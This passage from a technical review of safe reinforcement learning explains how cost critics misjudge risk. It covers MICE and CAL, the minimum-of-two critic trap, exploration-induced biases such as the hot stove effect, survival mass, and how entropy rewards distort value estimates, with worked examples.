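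The sum under the square root is a pseudo-count, a measure of how often the agent has visited states like this one. Gao and colleagues took it from research on exploration, where a low count earns a novelty bonus that draws the agent towards unfamiliar states. In MICE the count covers only unsafe states, and a high count adds a penalty that pushes the agent away from familiar dangers. The penalty gives no warning of hazards unlike any in the memory.

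A fixed weight β could make the agent too cautious, so MICE adjusts it after each update:

$$\beta \leftarrow \max\left(0,\; \gamma^n\left(\beta - \frac{\alpha\,\varepsilon_n}{c^I}\right)\right)$$

Here α is the critic's step size, n is the number of updates so far, and ε_n is the estimate minus the cost measured in recent runs. With β = 1, α = 0.1 and an intrinsic cost of 0.5, an estimate that is 2 too low makes the bracket 1.4, so the penalty grows. An estimate that is 2 too high makes it 0.6.

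The factor γ^n then shrinks the result towards zero as training goes on. At γ = 0.99, the factor is below 0.01 after 500 updates. Gao and colleagues' proof that the estimates converge to the true optimal costs relies on this shrinkage. The proof also assumes that the values are stored in a table and that the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, so it doesn't guarantee that a neural network's underestimate will disappear before the penalty does.

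They also prove an upper limit on the cost of each new policy:

$$J_c(\pi_{k+1}) \le d - I + \frac{\sqrt{2\varphi}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

I is the expected total of the weighted intrinsic costs, φ limits how far the policy may change in one update, and ϵ is the largest average change in expected cost, at any state, from taking one action under the new policy instead of the old one. The intrinsic cost makes this bound tighter than CPO's. But with the settings used in the experiments, φ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the last term is about 1,400 times ϵ. If ϵ were 0.02, that term would add 28 to a limit of 25, so the bound offers little practical assurance.

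The experiments are more encouraging. Gao and colleagues trained agents on four navigation tasks and four running tasks with speed limits, using 10 million steps per run, six runs per method and a cost limit of 25. In the running tasks, MICE stayed within the limit throughout training. In the navigation tasks, it broke the limit much less than the baseline methods did and earned similar or higher reward. They report these results only as plotted curves, so they give no exact figure for the reduction.

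The estimates under MICE also moved close to the measured costs, partly because MICE uses measured costs to set β. A good average doesn't show that MICE raised the estimates in the right states. Better evidence comes from a test in which Gao and colleagues replaced the intrinsic cost with constants of 3, 5 and 15, applied equally to safe and dangerous states. Reward fell, and the agent broke its limit more often with a constant of 5 than with 3. So the benefit of MICE does not come simply from adding cost everywhere.

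### CAL: a margin for disagreement between critics

Wu and colleagues' method, CAL (Conservative Augmented Lagrangian), doesn't need a record of past accidents. It trains an ensemble of four or six cost critics on the same data, with different starting weights, and uses their disagreement as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. Both the policy and the multiplier then use a deliberately high estimate:

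$$\hat Q_c^{\text{high}} = \text{mean} + k \times \text{standard deviation}$$

For example, if four critics estimate an action's cost at 4, 6, 6 and 8, the mean is 6 and the standard deviation is 1.4. With k = 0.5, the setting for almost all tasks, the high estimate is 6.7, which is within a limit of 8. With k = 2, it is 8.8, which exceeds the limit. Unlike a fixed safety margin, the amount added to the mean shrinks as the critics come to agree. But critics that have seen no accidents may agree on a cost that is far too low.

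With k = 0, agents broke their limits much more often, and on two navigation tasks they never settled on a policy that met the limit. Very large values of k reduced reward, because the agent rejected permissible policies along with dangerous ones. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) makes the same trade-off in offline reinforcement learning, using the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation to judge whether actions are safe.

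CAL limits the lost reward with an augmented Lagrangian, which adds a squared penalty for exceeding the limit. In effect, it replaces the multiplier λ in the policy update with

$$\tilde\lambda = \max\left(0,\; \lambda + \rho\,(\hat Q_c^{\text{high}} - d)\right)$$

where ρ is a fixed strength. Suppose λ is 3, ρ is 10 and the limit d is 8. At an estimated cost of 8.2, the effective penalty rises at once to 5. At 7.8 it drops to 1, and at 7.7 or below it is zero. An ordinary multiplier would still be near 3 in each case, because it changes only gradually, and the agent would go on reducing cost after it had met the limit.

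This quicker response keeps the policy near the limit instead of letting it swing back and forth. The agent then gathers more data on the policies it is likely to use, the critics' estimates for those policies differ less, and the safety margin narrows. In Wu and colleagues' two example tasks, the high estimate gradually approached the measured cost during training. Reward and cost oscillated severely with ρ = 0, while a very large ρ slowed the improvement in reward.

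On simulated navigation and running tasks, with six runs each, CAL outperformed three other off-policy methods when data were limited. It also matched the reward of the best on-policy methods, which learn only from the current policy's data, with far fewer samples than the 5 million they used. CAL usually updates its networks 20 times per step, more often than the other methods did by default. On two tasks, Wu and colleagues gave the other off-policy methods extra updates, which improved their rewards but didn't help them stay within their limits.

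Wu and colleagues also tested CAL outside simulation, on an advertising platform where a program bids for slots on behalf of advertisers. The program had to maximize the advertisers' total payments while meeting each one's target return on investment. They used 204.8 million bidding records from 47,244 advertisers over four weeks and updated the policy only once a week. The table compares CAL with CUP, the rival method with the highest payments every week. Payments are in normalized units.

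| Week | CAL: payments | CAL: targets missed | CUP: payments | CUP: targets missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 656 | 30.6% | 433 | 31.9% |
| 2 | 373 | 23.0% | 117 | 22.6% |
| 3 | 209 | 18.2% | 59 | 20.9% |
| 4 | 226 | 17.3% | 96 | 19.5% |

CAL brought in far higher payments each week, and in the last two weeks it also had the lowest rate of missed targets among the five methods tested. It still missed more than one target in six. The harm here is a poor financial return, which happens often and is therefore much easier to learn about than a rare accident.

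CAL had a smaller safety advantage in an independent comparison. Li and colleagues tested it in simulated driving against a version of SAC-Lagrangian that already had a conservative cost critic. In 2,000 test drives through an intersection, CAL had 23 collisions and SAC-Lagrangian had 33. When overtaking on a highway, CAL had 186 and SAC-Lagrangian had 194. Their own method, COX-Q, had 12 collisions at the intersection and 99 on the highway. Its critics predict a range of possible costs, and it discards the lowest predictions before training on the rest. COX-Q also explores differently, so its lower collision counts can't be attributed to the critics alone. Li and colleagues trained each method only once on these tasks.

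CAL has another weakness that a better critic would not fix. The cost limit applies to a whole episode, but CAL updates its multiplier using the average cost estimate over stored states from all stages of an episode. Suppose an episode has ten steps, each with a cost of 1. Ignoring discounting, the cost still to come is 10 at the start and 1 at the last step, so the average over all ten states is 5.5. With a limit of 8, this policy would look safe even with a perfectly accurate critic, although its total cost of 10 exceeds the limit. Zhang and colleagues avoid the problem by updating the multiplier using only a separate store of starting states. Without this store, one of their simulated robots stayed far below its cost limit and another went far above it.

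### The minimum-of-two trap

Like TD3, SAC uses the lower of two reward critics' estimates in its targets. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a reward estimate that is too low is usually less dangerous than one that is too high, because it may only slow learning. An underestimate of cost, however, can drive the actor towards actions that only appear safe, while an overestimate may slow learning.

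A programmer who copies the reward critic's code for a cost critic may therefore make the agent optimistic about harm while trying to make it cautious. Taking the minimum estimate is pessimistic if the program records harm as a negative reward, but if it records harm as a positive cost, the pessimistic choice is the maximum. CAL takes the minimum for reward and a high estimate for cost.

The table uses the same five actions as before, with a true failure probability of 10 per cent and errors of 4 points. It assumes that the two critics' errors are independent.

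| Estimate used for each action | Average for one fixed action | Average of the lowest among five actions |
|---|---|---|
| One critic | 10.0% | 5.3% |
| Minimum of two | 7.7% | 3.8% |
| Average of two | 10.0% | 6.7% |
| Maximum of two | 12.3% | 8.5% |

Taking the minimum worsens the underestimate instead of correcting it. Taking the maximum removes most of the underestimate but not all, because choosing the lowest of five estimates lowers the result by more than the maximum raises it. When Gao and colleagues used the maximum of two cost critics with PID Lagrangian in two navigation tasks, the underestimate also shrank but didn't disappear. They attribute the remaining bias to the similarity of the two networks, but the table shows that some bias can remain even when the critics are fully independent.

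Goodall and Belardinelli (2023), in *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration*, deliberately trained safety critics on the lower of two target estimates to avoid overestimating cost and making the agent too cautious. But their system has one policy that maximizes reward and another that minimizes cost. Neither selects actions for their high cost estimates, so there is no maximization bias in cost for the minimum to correct.

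In preliminary tests on a small set of Atari games, the system still greatly reduced safety violations. Besides the critics, it uses a learned model of the game to simulate the next steps and check them for danger. The critics estimate what happens after the simulation ends, so an underestimate would mainly hide dangers further in the future.

Overcaution is a concern because an agent that overestimates an action's cost may stop trying it and never collect the data that would correct the mistake. If the agent underestimates the cost, it is more likely to take the action and discover the error, but it may have to suffer the harm first.

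## Exploratory behaviour: whose risk is measured and which failures go unseen

An agent with an accurate critic can still misjudge its risk if the critic evaluates a different policy from the one the agent follows. During training, the two policies usually differ because the agent explores, which means taking some actions that look inferior in order to learn about them. Learning methods differ in whether their risk estimates include the resulting accidents. Exploration also determines which data the agent collects, and so which of its errors it can correct.

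### Two correct estimates of the same cliff

Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction* (2018) compares two learning methods on a grid 12 squares wide and 4 high. The agent has to get from the bottom left corner to the bottom right, and the ten squares in between are a cliff. It loses 1 point for each move. If it steps into the cliff, it loses 100 points and returns to the start. The agent is ε-greedy with ε = 0.1, so it picks a direction at random one time in ten and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimated value.

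The two methods, Q-learning and SARSA, have different training targets:

$$\text{Q-learning: } r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') \qquad\quad \text{SARSA: } r + \gamma\, Q(s',a')$$

In SARSA's target, a′ is the action the agent takes next, which is sometimes random. SARSA therefore estimates the value of the exploring policy, including the effects of its random actions, whereas Q-learning estimates the value of a policy that always takes the best action.

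The shortest route runs along the edge of the cliff and takes 13 moves, while a route along the top row takes 17. The edge route is better by 4 points for an agent that never slips, and Q-learning learns to take it. But an exploring agent moves in any given wrong direction one time in forty, and on the edge route it makes eleven moves from squares next to the cliff. The chance of at least one fall is about 1 − 0.975¹¹, or 24 per cent. Each fall loses 100 points, so falls lower the average return by more than 24 points, far more than the detour does, and SARSA learns to keep away from the edge. SARSA also received more reward than Q-learning during training, although Q-learning had learned the values of the optimal policy.

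Each estimate is unbiased for the policy it describes but can be wrong for other policies. The table shows how well each method's estimate for the edge route fits three kinds of deployment.

| Deployment | Q-learning's estimate | SARSA's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| No random moves | Accurate | Overcautious |
| As many random moves as in training | Overconfident | Accurate |
| More random moves than in training | Overconfident | Overconfident |

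SARSA's caution depends on continued exploration. Sutton and Barto note that if ε is gradually reduced to zero, both SARSA and Q-learning converge to the optimal policy, which in their cliff-walking example follows the cliff's edge. Neither method therefore protects a team that phases out exploration in simulation and then installs the policy on a robot with unreliable motors.

Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, tested a simulated four-legged robot under conditions like these. Their baseline used PPO (proximal policy optimization), which, like SARSA, learns from the current policy's exploratory actions. They also varied the simulated physics during training to make the policy more robust. The baseline's success rate still collapsed when they added random errors to the robot's actions in testing,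 even when the errors were infrequent.

The designer of a cost critic has the same choice of target. If the target assumes that the agent will always take its preferred action, the critic leaves out the harm that exploration causes. Its estimate may be right for the finished agent, but it understates the risk during training.

### Why abandoned options look worse than they are

Suppose a gamble pays +1 or −1 with equal chance, so its true mean is 0. An agent tries it once, and tries it a second time only if it wins the first. Half the time it loses and stops with an average of −1. A quarter of the time it wins twice and has an average of +1, and in the remaining quarter a win and a loss average 0. The expected final average is

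$$\tfrac12(-1) + \tfrac14(+1) + \tfrac14(0) = -0.25$$

If the agent instead keeps going until its first loss, the expected average falls to −0.39.

The payoffs were fair and the agent averaged them correctly, but it tried again only after a lucky start. Another try tended to pull a high average back towards 0, while a low average was never corrected.

Nie, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, proved that this happens under a wide range of rules for deciding what to try next. They assume two conditions. The first, called Exploit, is that if the rule selects an option when its average is low, it would also select it if the average were higher and everything else were the same. The second is that when the rule passes over an option, that option's results don't affect which of the others it selects. For every option k and any number of rounds T fixed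 in advance, the observed average is then too low or exactly right in expectation:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\bar X_T^{(k)}\big] \le \mu_k$$

It is exactly right only if the number of times the agent tries the option doesn't depend on the option's results. The theorem covers ε-greedy agents and lil' UCB, a rule that favours options the agent has tried few times.

The best option's estimated success rate can have the largest bias. Suppose one option succeeds 90 per cent of the time and another 50 per cent. The agent tries each once and gives a third try to whichever did better, or to the 90 per cent option if they tie. Nie and colleagues' formulas show that the 90 per cent option's estimate is too low by 0.0225 on average, and the other's by 0.0125.

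More data removes the error only for options that the agent keeps trying. In simulations with three options and 500 rounds, the best option's bias soon vanished under lil' UCB, but levelled off below zero under a purely greedy rule. A greedy agent can settle permanently on an inferior option, which leaves the best option's average too low. The inferior options could stay underestimated under both rules, though less severely under lil' UCB.

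Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019) argue in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* that the title of Nie and colleagues' paper is misleading, because its theorem applies only to an option and a time chosen in advance. They distinguish three ways that results can influence an average.

| What depends on the results | Example | Error in the average |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling: how often the agent tries an option | More tries after good results | Too low |
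| Stopping: when the experiment ends | It ends once the average is high enough | Too high |
| Choosing: which option the analyst looks at | The one with the highest average | Too high |

When all three operate together, the net error can have either sign. For a fixed option, Shin and colleagues give an exact formula, where N is the number of tries and μ̂ the observed average:

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat\mu - \mu] = -\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\hat\mu, N)}{\mathbb{E}[N]}$$

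In the two-try gamble, the average and the number of tries have a covariance of 0.375, because good averages go with more tries. Dividing −0.375 by the expected number of tries, 1.5, gives −0.25, as before.

The rule for stopping a safety test can bias the estimated failure rate. Suppose engineers run a machine until it first fails and report one failure divided by the number of runs. If the true failure rate is 1 per cent, Shin and colleagues' formula for this case gives an average estimate of about 4.7 per cent. The average is too high because an early failure produces a very high estimate and ends the test before more runs can correct it, so the engineers would be overcautious on average.

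### The hot stove effect

Research on organizations and psychology had already described learners who remain too wary of whatever once hurt them. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and afterwards avoided cold ones too. They showed that learners who repeat what has worked become biased against risky and new options. Slower or less precise learning weakens the bias, but it also makes learners stay longer with options that really are bad.

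*Why Most People Disapprove of Me* (Denrell, 2005) applies the idea to first impressions. People tend to avoid those they dislike, so bad first impressions last longer than good ones. Bad impressions are more likely to change if people meet often for other reasons.

A learner can come to underestimate an option just by sampling it less after poor results, without avoiding it completely. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, considers a learner who takes two samples from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If their average is positive, the learner takes ten more samples, and otherwise only one more. The expected final average is −0.141, and 58.7 per cent of learners end with a negative average. The bias grows in proportion to the standard deviation, so learners underestimate options with more variable outcomes by a larger amount.

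Denrell also proves that the bias reverses if the learner takes more samples after bad results. A safety team that retests only the routes that look dangerous would therefore tend to become overconfident. Retesting would correct its false alarms, but routes that had looked safe by luck would keep their low risk estimates.

Adjusting for sample size doesn't fully solve the problem. A Bayesian learner, who combines the data with a correct prior, gives less weight to small samples. In Denrell's model, the beliefs of many such learners average to the prior mean. But if the payoffs and the prior are normally distributed and better first impressions lead to more sampling, more than half of the learners end up with beliefs below that mean.

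The bias can also look like risk aversion that nobody programmed. Haupt and Narayanan (2022), in *Risk Preferences of Learning Algorithms*, offered an ε-greedy agent a choice between a sure payoff of 0 and a gamble on +1 or −1. They proved that if exploration fades slowly enough, the probability of choosing the sure payoff approaches 1. While the gamble's running total is positive, the agent keeps gambling, and the total soon falls below zero. Once it is negative, the agent gambles only when it explores, so the total takes much longer to recover. The agent can prefer the sure payoff for a while even if the gamble is better on average.

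Haupt and Narayanan restored risk neutrality in two ways. One gives more weight to payoffs from actions the agent was unlikely to choose, and the other adds a bonus to the estimates of actions it has seldom tried. Because the bonus works by sending the agent back to options that went badly, it can cause harm when those options are dangerous.

Some lasting wariness is compatible with optimal learning. *Rationally Biased Learning* (2017) studies a learner that follows the Gittins index, a rule that weighs the value of further experiments against their downsides. It proves that if this learner ever stops experimenting with a risky option, it stops right after a bad outcome.

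A more damaging version appears in safe reinforcement learning. In *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025) trained an agent to cross a small island grid without entering the water. Entering it brought a penalty and ended the attempt. After early failures, the agent gave low values to every square, including safe ones. It then moved back and forth between two or three squares near the start and did not reliably reach the goal. When the researchers also gave the agent its distance from the nearest water, it learned to tell safe squares from risky ones and found the best route. The problem therefore arose partly because the network had generalized the penalty too widely, and the agent's retreat kept it from collecting the data that would have corrected this.

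Since designers usually can't supply such distances, Mani and colleagues trained a second network to predict how many steps each state is from harm. The network learned from the agent's past experience, including data from earlier policies, and the agent received its predictions as an extra input. Across simulated manipulation, driving and navigation tasks, agents with this input learned faster and violated fewer constraints during training.

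### Rejected options look too bad, chosen ones too good

The hot stove effect pushes estimates down and maximization bias pushes them up, and both can occur in the same data. If both options in the earlier three-round experiment instead succeed half the time, each option's estimate averages 0.4375 over the eight equally likely outcomes, below the true value of 0.5. Yet the higher of the two estimates averages 0.6875 and the lower 0.1875. An agent that relies on the option with the higher estimate therefore expects too much of it, on average, and too little of the one it rejects.

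The signs are reversed for costs, so the agent tends to keep overestimating the cost of routes it has abandoned and to underestimate the cost of routes it uses.

### Failures that the agent has never seen

If a route has a 1 per cent chance of failure per trip, the probability of seeing no failure in 100 trips is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. If many robots each make 100 trips and those that see a failure abandon the route, all the robots still using it will estimate its failure rate as zero.

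A safety critic trained on 100 trips without a failure is likely to learn much the same thing. Every training label is "safe", so a failure probability of zero fits the data perfectly, and bootstrapping carries that estimate back to earlier states. The network may still predict some risk if the route resembles places where failures have occurred, but nothing in the route's own data would lead it to do so. Those data can't rule out a much higher risk either, because a route with a 3 per cent failure rate would still have a 5 per cent chance of producing 100 trips without a failure.

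Even after a failure, the critic may rarely train on it. If an off-policy method has stored 100,000 steps and only one led to a failure, about one in 390 random batches of 256 steps will include it. New failures become rarer as the policy improves, and Ju and colleagues warn that the critic can then forget dangers it had learned.

Their solution is to store safe and unsafe examples separately and draw a fixed share of every batch from each store. The critic then keeps training on old failures, however rare new ones become. But the fixed share can make failures look more common than they are. If 1 per cent of all examples are unsafe and half of each batch comes from the unsafe store, the sampling multiplies the critic's estimated odds of failure by 99. A state with a true failure probability of 1 per cent gets an estimate of 50 per cent. The critic can still rank states by danger, but an agent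 that treated its output as a probability would be very overcautious unless the designer corrected for the sampling.

In Ju and colleagues' tests, the complete system succeeded more often than PPO under both action errors and external pushes. It also includes an ensemble of critics and a filter that changes risky actions, so the improvement can't be attributed to the separate stores alone.

Separate storage also does not help with actions the agent has never tried. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) describes this problem in safety critics that learn only from a cautious policy's actions. If the task is to move a bag across a table, the cautious policy may never grasp the bag, so the critic has almost no data on dragging it, even though the critic will have to evaluate this kind of action once the robot starts work.

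*Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (2025) reports failures that suggest a similar gap. Its agent explores with one policy and switches to a separate safety policy when it detects danger. In a cart-pole balancing task, every mistake in the runs analysed happened after the safety policy had taken over. The researchers concluded that the switch came too late and that the safety policy probably had little training in those states. One safety policy led to no mistakes in three training runs, while the worst led to more than 25.

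### Missing survival mass

Failures can distort an estimate even when the agent has seen many of them. *Arrive and Survive* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) identifies such an error in contrastive reinforcement learning, which trains agents to reach whatever goal they are given. The method pairs an action from a recorded episode with a later position from the same episode, and treats that position as a goal the action led to. The critic learns to tell such goals from positions that belong to other examples.

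The program picks a position h steps later with probability (1 − γ)γ^(h−1), so near positions are more likely than distant ones. If the robot falls after L steps, later positions don't exist, and the standard method scales up the probabilities of the remaining ones until they add up to 1. This discards the information that most of the future is missing. Li, Duan and colleagues call the share that remains the survival mass:

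$$\hat Z = 1-\gamma^{L}$$

Suppose γ is 0.99 and two actions both take a robot to its goal on the next step. After the first action, the robot stays there for 20 steps and then falls. After the second, it stays for 500 steps before falling. The survival masses are 0.18 and 0.99, and these equal the actions' true values because the robot spends all the time before it falls at the goal. The standard method gives both actions a value of 1, which is 5.5 times the first action's true value.

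In general, the estimate can't be below the true value on average, because the method divides each episode's contribution by its survival mass, which is never more than 1. The estimator is biased, although the recorded data and the objective may be sound. This overestimate of reward is also a misjudgment of risk, because it comes from leaving out the consequences of failure.

Li, Duan and colleagues made two corrections. The first multiplies each training example's weight by its survival mass, so that short episodes no longer count too much. The second trains a small network to predict each action's survival mass, Z, and the agent then chooses actions by the critic's score plus log Z. In the example, this subtracts 1.7 from the score of the action that leads to a fall and only 0.01 from the other. The only safety information needed is whether an episode ended in failure.

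They tested the method on 12 simulated navigation and walking tasks, with five training runs each and a limit of 1,000 steps per episode. They made failures more common by making the ground slippery in the walking tasks and weakening the humanoid robot's joints. The table gives results for five tasks before and after the corrections. "Ant" is a four-legged robot.

| Task | Steps at goal | Steps survived | Episodes that reached the goal |
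|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal | 1.9 → 2.0 | 555 → 632 | 82% → 83% |
| Ant Goal | 277 → 684 | 422 → 911 | 87% → 81% |
| Ant Big Maze | 122 → 371 | 300 → 768 | 62% → 52% |
| Humanoid Goal | 22 → 266 | 146 → 386 | 61% → 79% |
| Humanoid Big Pitfall | 8 → 474 | 112 → 647 | 31% → 67% |

The corrected agents' average survival time and time at the goal rose in all 12 tasks. The share of episodes in which they reached the goal rose in seven tasks but fell in the other five, all of which used the ant robot.

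Most of the benefit came from the log Z term. In a separate test on Humanoid Goal with smaller networks, agents trained with the standard method survived 114 steps on average. Reweighting the examples raised this to 146, adding log Z alone raised it to 397, and doing both raised it to 413. Learning the survival mass by bootstrapping was less reliable than learning it directly from whole episodes, and made performance much worse in two of the tasks tested.

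The corrected method can still make the survival mass too high near the time limit, as Li, Duan and colleagues acknowledge. When the randomly chosen number of steps runs past the end of an episode without a failure, the method labels the robot as having survived. Ten steps before the limit, this happens about 90 per cent of the time, even if the robot was about to fall.

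## Entropy regularization: what a reward for randomness does to value estimates

Some designers encourage exploration by adding a reward for random behaviour, which keeps the agent from settling too early on one course of action. The critic's targets include this reward, so states in which the agent can act randomly get a higher value estimate than the task's own rewards justify.

The randomness of a policy in a state s is its entropy:

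$$\mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot|s)) = -\sum_a \pi(a|s)\,\log \pi(a|s)$$

A policy that always takes the same action has an entropy of 0. One that picks among four actions with equal probability has an entropy of log 4 (about 1.39, using the natural logarithm), the highest possible with four actions. At each step, an entropy-regularized agent receives the ordinary reward plus α times the entropy of its policy, where α is the temperature. SAC, the algorithm underlying SAC-Lagrangian, works this way.

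### The soft value

The soft value of an action counts rewards from the current step onwards but entropy only from the next step, as Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mind Your Entropy*, point out. The current action is already fixed, so no randomness remains in it:

$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t r_t + \alpha\sum_{t\ge 1}\gamma^t\,\mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot|s_t))\Big]$$

The soft value of a state also includes the entropy of the choice the agent makes there:

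$$V(s) = \sum_a \pi(a|s)\big[Q(s,a) - \alpha\log\pi(a|s)\big]$$

To find the policy that makes V(s) as large as possible for given values of Q, let Z be the sum of exp(Q(s,a)/α) over all actions, and let w(a) = exp(Q(s,a)/α)/Z. The weights w(a) add up to 1, so they form a policy. Since Q(s,a) = α log w(a) + α log Z, the soft value becomes

$$V(s) = \alpha\log Z - \alpha\sum_a \pi(a|s)\log\frac{\pi(a|s)}{w(a)}$$

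The remaining sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between π and w, a measure of difference that is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. The best policy is therefore w, known as the softmax policy, and its value is

$$V(s) = \alpha\log\sum_a \exp\big(Q(s,a)/\alpha\big)$$

Suppose two routes have soft values of 10 and 9, and neither offers any further entropy bonus. At α = 1, the agent takes the better route 73 per cent of the time and earns 9.73 on average. The entropy of its choice adds 0.58, so the state has a soft value of 10.31, which is more than the agent can earn on either route. At α = 0.1, the agent almost always takes the better route, and the soft value is 10.00.

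With |A| actions to choose from, the entropy at each step lies between 0 and log |A|. The soft value of a state can therefore exceed the reward that the policy will collect by at most

$$\frac{\alpha\log|A|}{1-\gamma}$$

With α = 0.1, four actions and γ = 0.99, the entropy bonus can raise the soft value of a state by as much as about 13.9, and that of an action, which leaves out the first step's entropy, by about 13.7. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy can be worth more than 100, so the inflation can be substantial even at a low temperature.

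Chi and colleagues give the same expression as a limit on a different quantity, the reward an agent loses by following the best entropy-regularized policy instead of the best ordinary one. Entropy over a list of actions is never negative, so the best ordinary policy has a soft value at least as high as its reward. The best regularized policy has a soft value at least as high as that, and at most 13.9 points of it can be entropy, so its reward is within 13.9 points of the best possible. This limit applies to total reward, so a policy that meets it may still have lost those points through accidents.

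This inflation comes from the changed objective, not from estimation error. It would be harmless if every state allowed the same entropy, but some allow far more than others.

### Continuous actions can reverse the sign

For a motor that can apply any force within a range, the sum in the entropy formula becomes an integral over a probability density. A density can be greater than 1, so the entropy can be negative. If the policy spreads its choices evenly over an interval of width w, the entropy is log w, which is 0.69 for the whole range from −1 to 1 and −2.3 for an interval 0.1 wide. The entropy also depends on the units, and expressing the same forces in numbers ten times smaller lowers it by 2.3 per action dimension.

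SAC normally adjusts α during training, raising it when the policy's entropy is below a target and lowering it when the entropy is above. According to Zhan and colleagues, the usual target is minus the number of action dimensions, so a robot with six motors would have a target of −6. If the policy's entropy stays there with α = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the entropy term subtracts 0.6 at every step, and the soft value of a state is 60 below the reward the robot will earn. The critic can therefore overestimate reward early in training, when the policy is very random, and underestimate it later.

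A cost critic usually leaves out the entropy term, so entropy affects its estimate only through the policy it evaluates. Like SARSA's estimate in the cliff walk, that estimate may be too cautious for an agent that acts randomly in training but not after deployment. If the entropy reward draws the agent towards a hazard, an accurate cost critic will still predict the harm. If the designer instead subtracts harm from the reward, a single critic combines harm and entropy in one estimate, where 13.9 points of entropy can outweigh 10 points of expected damage.

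Copying the reward critic's code to build a cost critic can cause trouble here, as it can with the minimum of two critics. A cost critic that kept the entropy term would add α times the entropy to the estimated cost. If the entropy were positive, this would make the agent overcautious. The six-motor robot above has negative entropy, so its cost estimates would be about 60 points too low.

### When an episode ends, so does the entropy

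The entropy term distorts an agent's decisions about whether to continue an episode, because the agent receives an entropy reward at every step until the episode ends and none afterwards. *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?* (Yu, Zhang and Xu, 2022) calls this effect reward inflation.

The paper's example is a chain of five squares. The agent starts at the left end, loses 0.05 points for each step on the first four squares, and finishes when it reaches the fifth. Its action is a number between −1 and 1, and only numbers from 0.8 upwards move it right. To go straight to the end, the agent must choose from an interval 0.2 wide, with an entropy of −1.6. To stay at the start, it can choose from an interval 1.8 wide, with an entropy of 0.59. At α = 0.2 and γ = 0.99, the two policies compare as follows.

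| Policy | Reward only | Soft value |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight to the end | −0.2 | −1.5 |
| Stay at the start for ever | −5.0 | +6.8 |

With α fixed at 0.2, SAC made hardly any progress on this task. When α could adjust, it learned to finish every time, but more slowly than two variants that Yu and colleagues propose. SACLite keeps the entropy term when it updates the policy but removes it from the critic's targets. SACZero subtracts a running average from the entropy reward, so that the reward averages about zero. All three methods did equally well in another version of the task, where the episode continued after the agent reached the fifth square and the agent could keep collecting the entropy reward there.

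The same incentive affected a simulated two-legged robot that earned points for moving forward and lost 100 for falling, which also ended the episode. Partway through training, the robot began sitting on the ground in the splits, which kept the episode going without any risk of a fall. The entropy reward faded soon afterwards, but the robot took much longer to stop doing this.

This robot was overcautious, but a negative entropy term can make it too willing to fall. Suppose the six-motor robot earns 0.5 points a step. After subtracting 0.6 for entropy, it loses 0.1 a step, or 10 points in the long run. A fall that ends the episode with a penalty of 5 then looks better than carrying on, although carrying on would earn 50 points of real reward. Yu and colleagues note that agents with negative entropy tend to end their tasks too early.

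Entropy can also interfere with meeting a cost limit when violations don't end the episode. Yu and colleagues trained agents on six Safety Gym tasks that allowed an average of one violation per 2,000 steps. SAC still exceeded the limit on the two object-pushing tasks after 5 million steps, whereas SACLite and SACZero met it on all six tasks. The multiplier in these tests used measured violations, so an underestimate by a cost critic could not have affected it directly. Yu and colleagues attribute the failure to instability from changing both the multiplier and the temperature during training, since each change altered the values the critic was learning.

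### A state where nothing matters looks attractive

Once a car is skidding out of control, steering makes little difference, so an agent can act randomly and collect the full entropy bonus. Staying on a narrow road requires precise steering, so the agent collects very little of the bonus. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) gives a small example in which this difference reverses the agent's preference.

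The agent first chooses a number between −1 and 1. A negative number leads to the good state and any other to the bad state, where it chooses a number again. In the good state, a number between −0.1 and 0.1 earns 1 point and anything else loses 20. In the bad state, every choice loses 1 point. With α = 1, the soft values are

$$V_{\text{good}} = \log\big(0.2\,e^{1} + 1.8\,e^{-20}\big) \approx -0.61, \qquad V_{\text{bad}} = \log\big(2\,e^{-1}\big) \approx -0.31$$

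| | Good state | Bad state |
|---|---|---|
| Reward the best soft policy earns | +1 | −1 |
| Entropy of that policy | −1.61 | +0.69 |
| Soft value | −0.61 | −0.31 |

With a discount factor of 0.99, the first choice is valued at −0.603 if it leads to the good state and −0.304 if it leads to the bad state, so the bad state looks better by 0.3 although it is worse by 2 points. In the good state, the policy chooses a number outside the safe interval less than once in 100 million times, so the agent avoids that state only because success there requires precision.

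The exact softmax policy would go to the bad state 57 per cent of the time. SAC did worse because its bell-shaped policy can't divide its choices between two separate regions. Its average choice settled in the middle of the bad half, and almost every attempt lost a point. PPO, trained without an entropy term, chose the good half. Zhang, Chang and Gao also trained a second critic alongside SAC's own, on the same experience but without entropy in its targets, and it chose the good half too, so the data was sufficient to find the right answer.

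The main theorem generalizes the example to any state in any decision problem with continuous actions. The construction inserts an extra step between that state and each state that can follow it. At the extra step, one set of actions leads to the original next state, and the rest lead to a new dead end. By choosing the widths of the two sets and the reward at the dead end, a designer can give the extra step any soft value. For example, when carrying on is worth 5, α = 1 and the dead end has a very low reward, the soft value is 5 + log 0.135, or about 3, if the actions that carry on occupy an interval 0.135 wide. It is about 7 if the interval is 7.4 wide. An agent that maximizes reward alone gets 5 in both cases.

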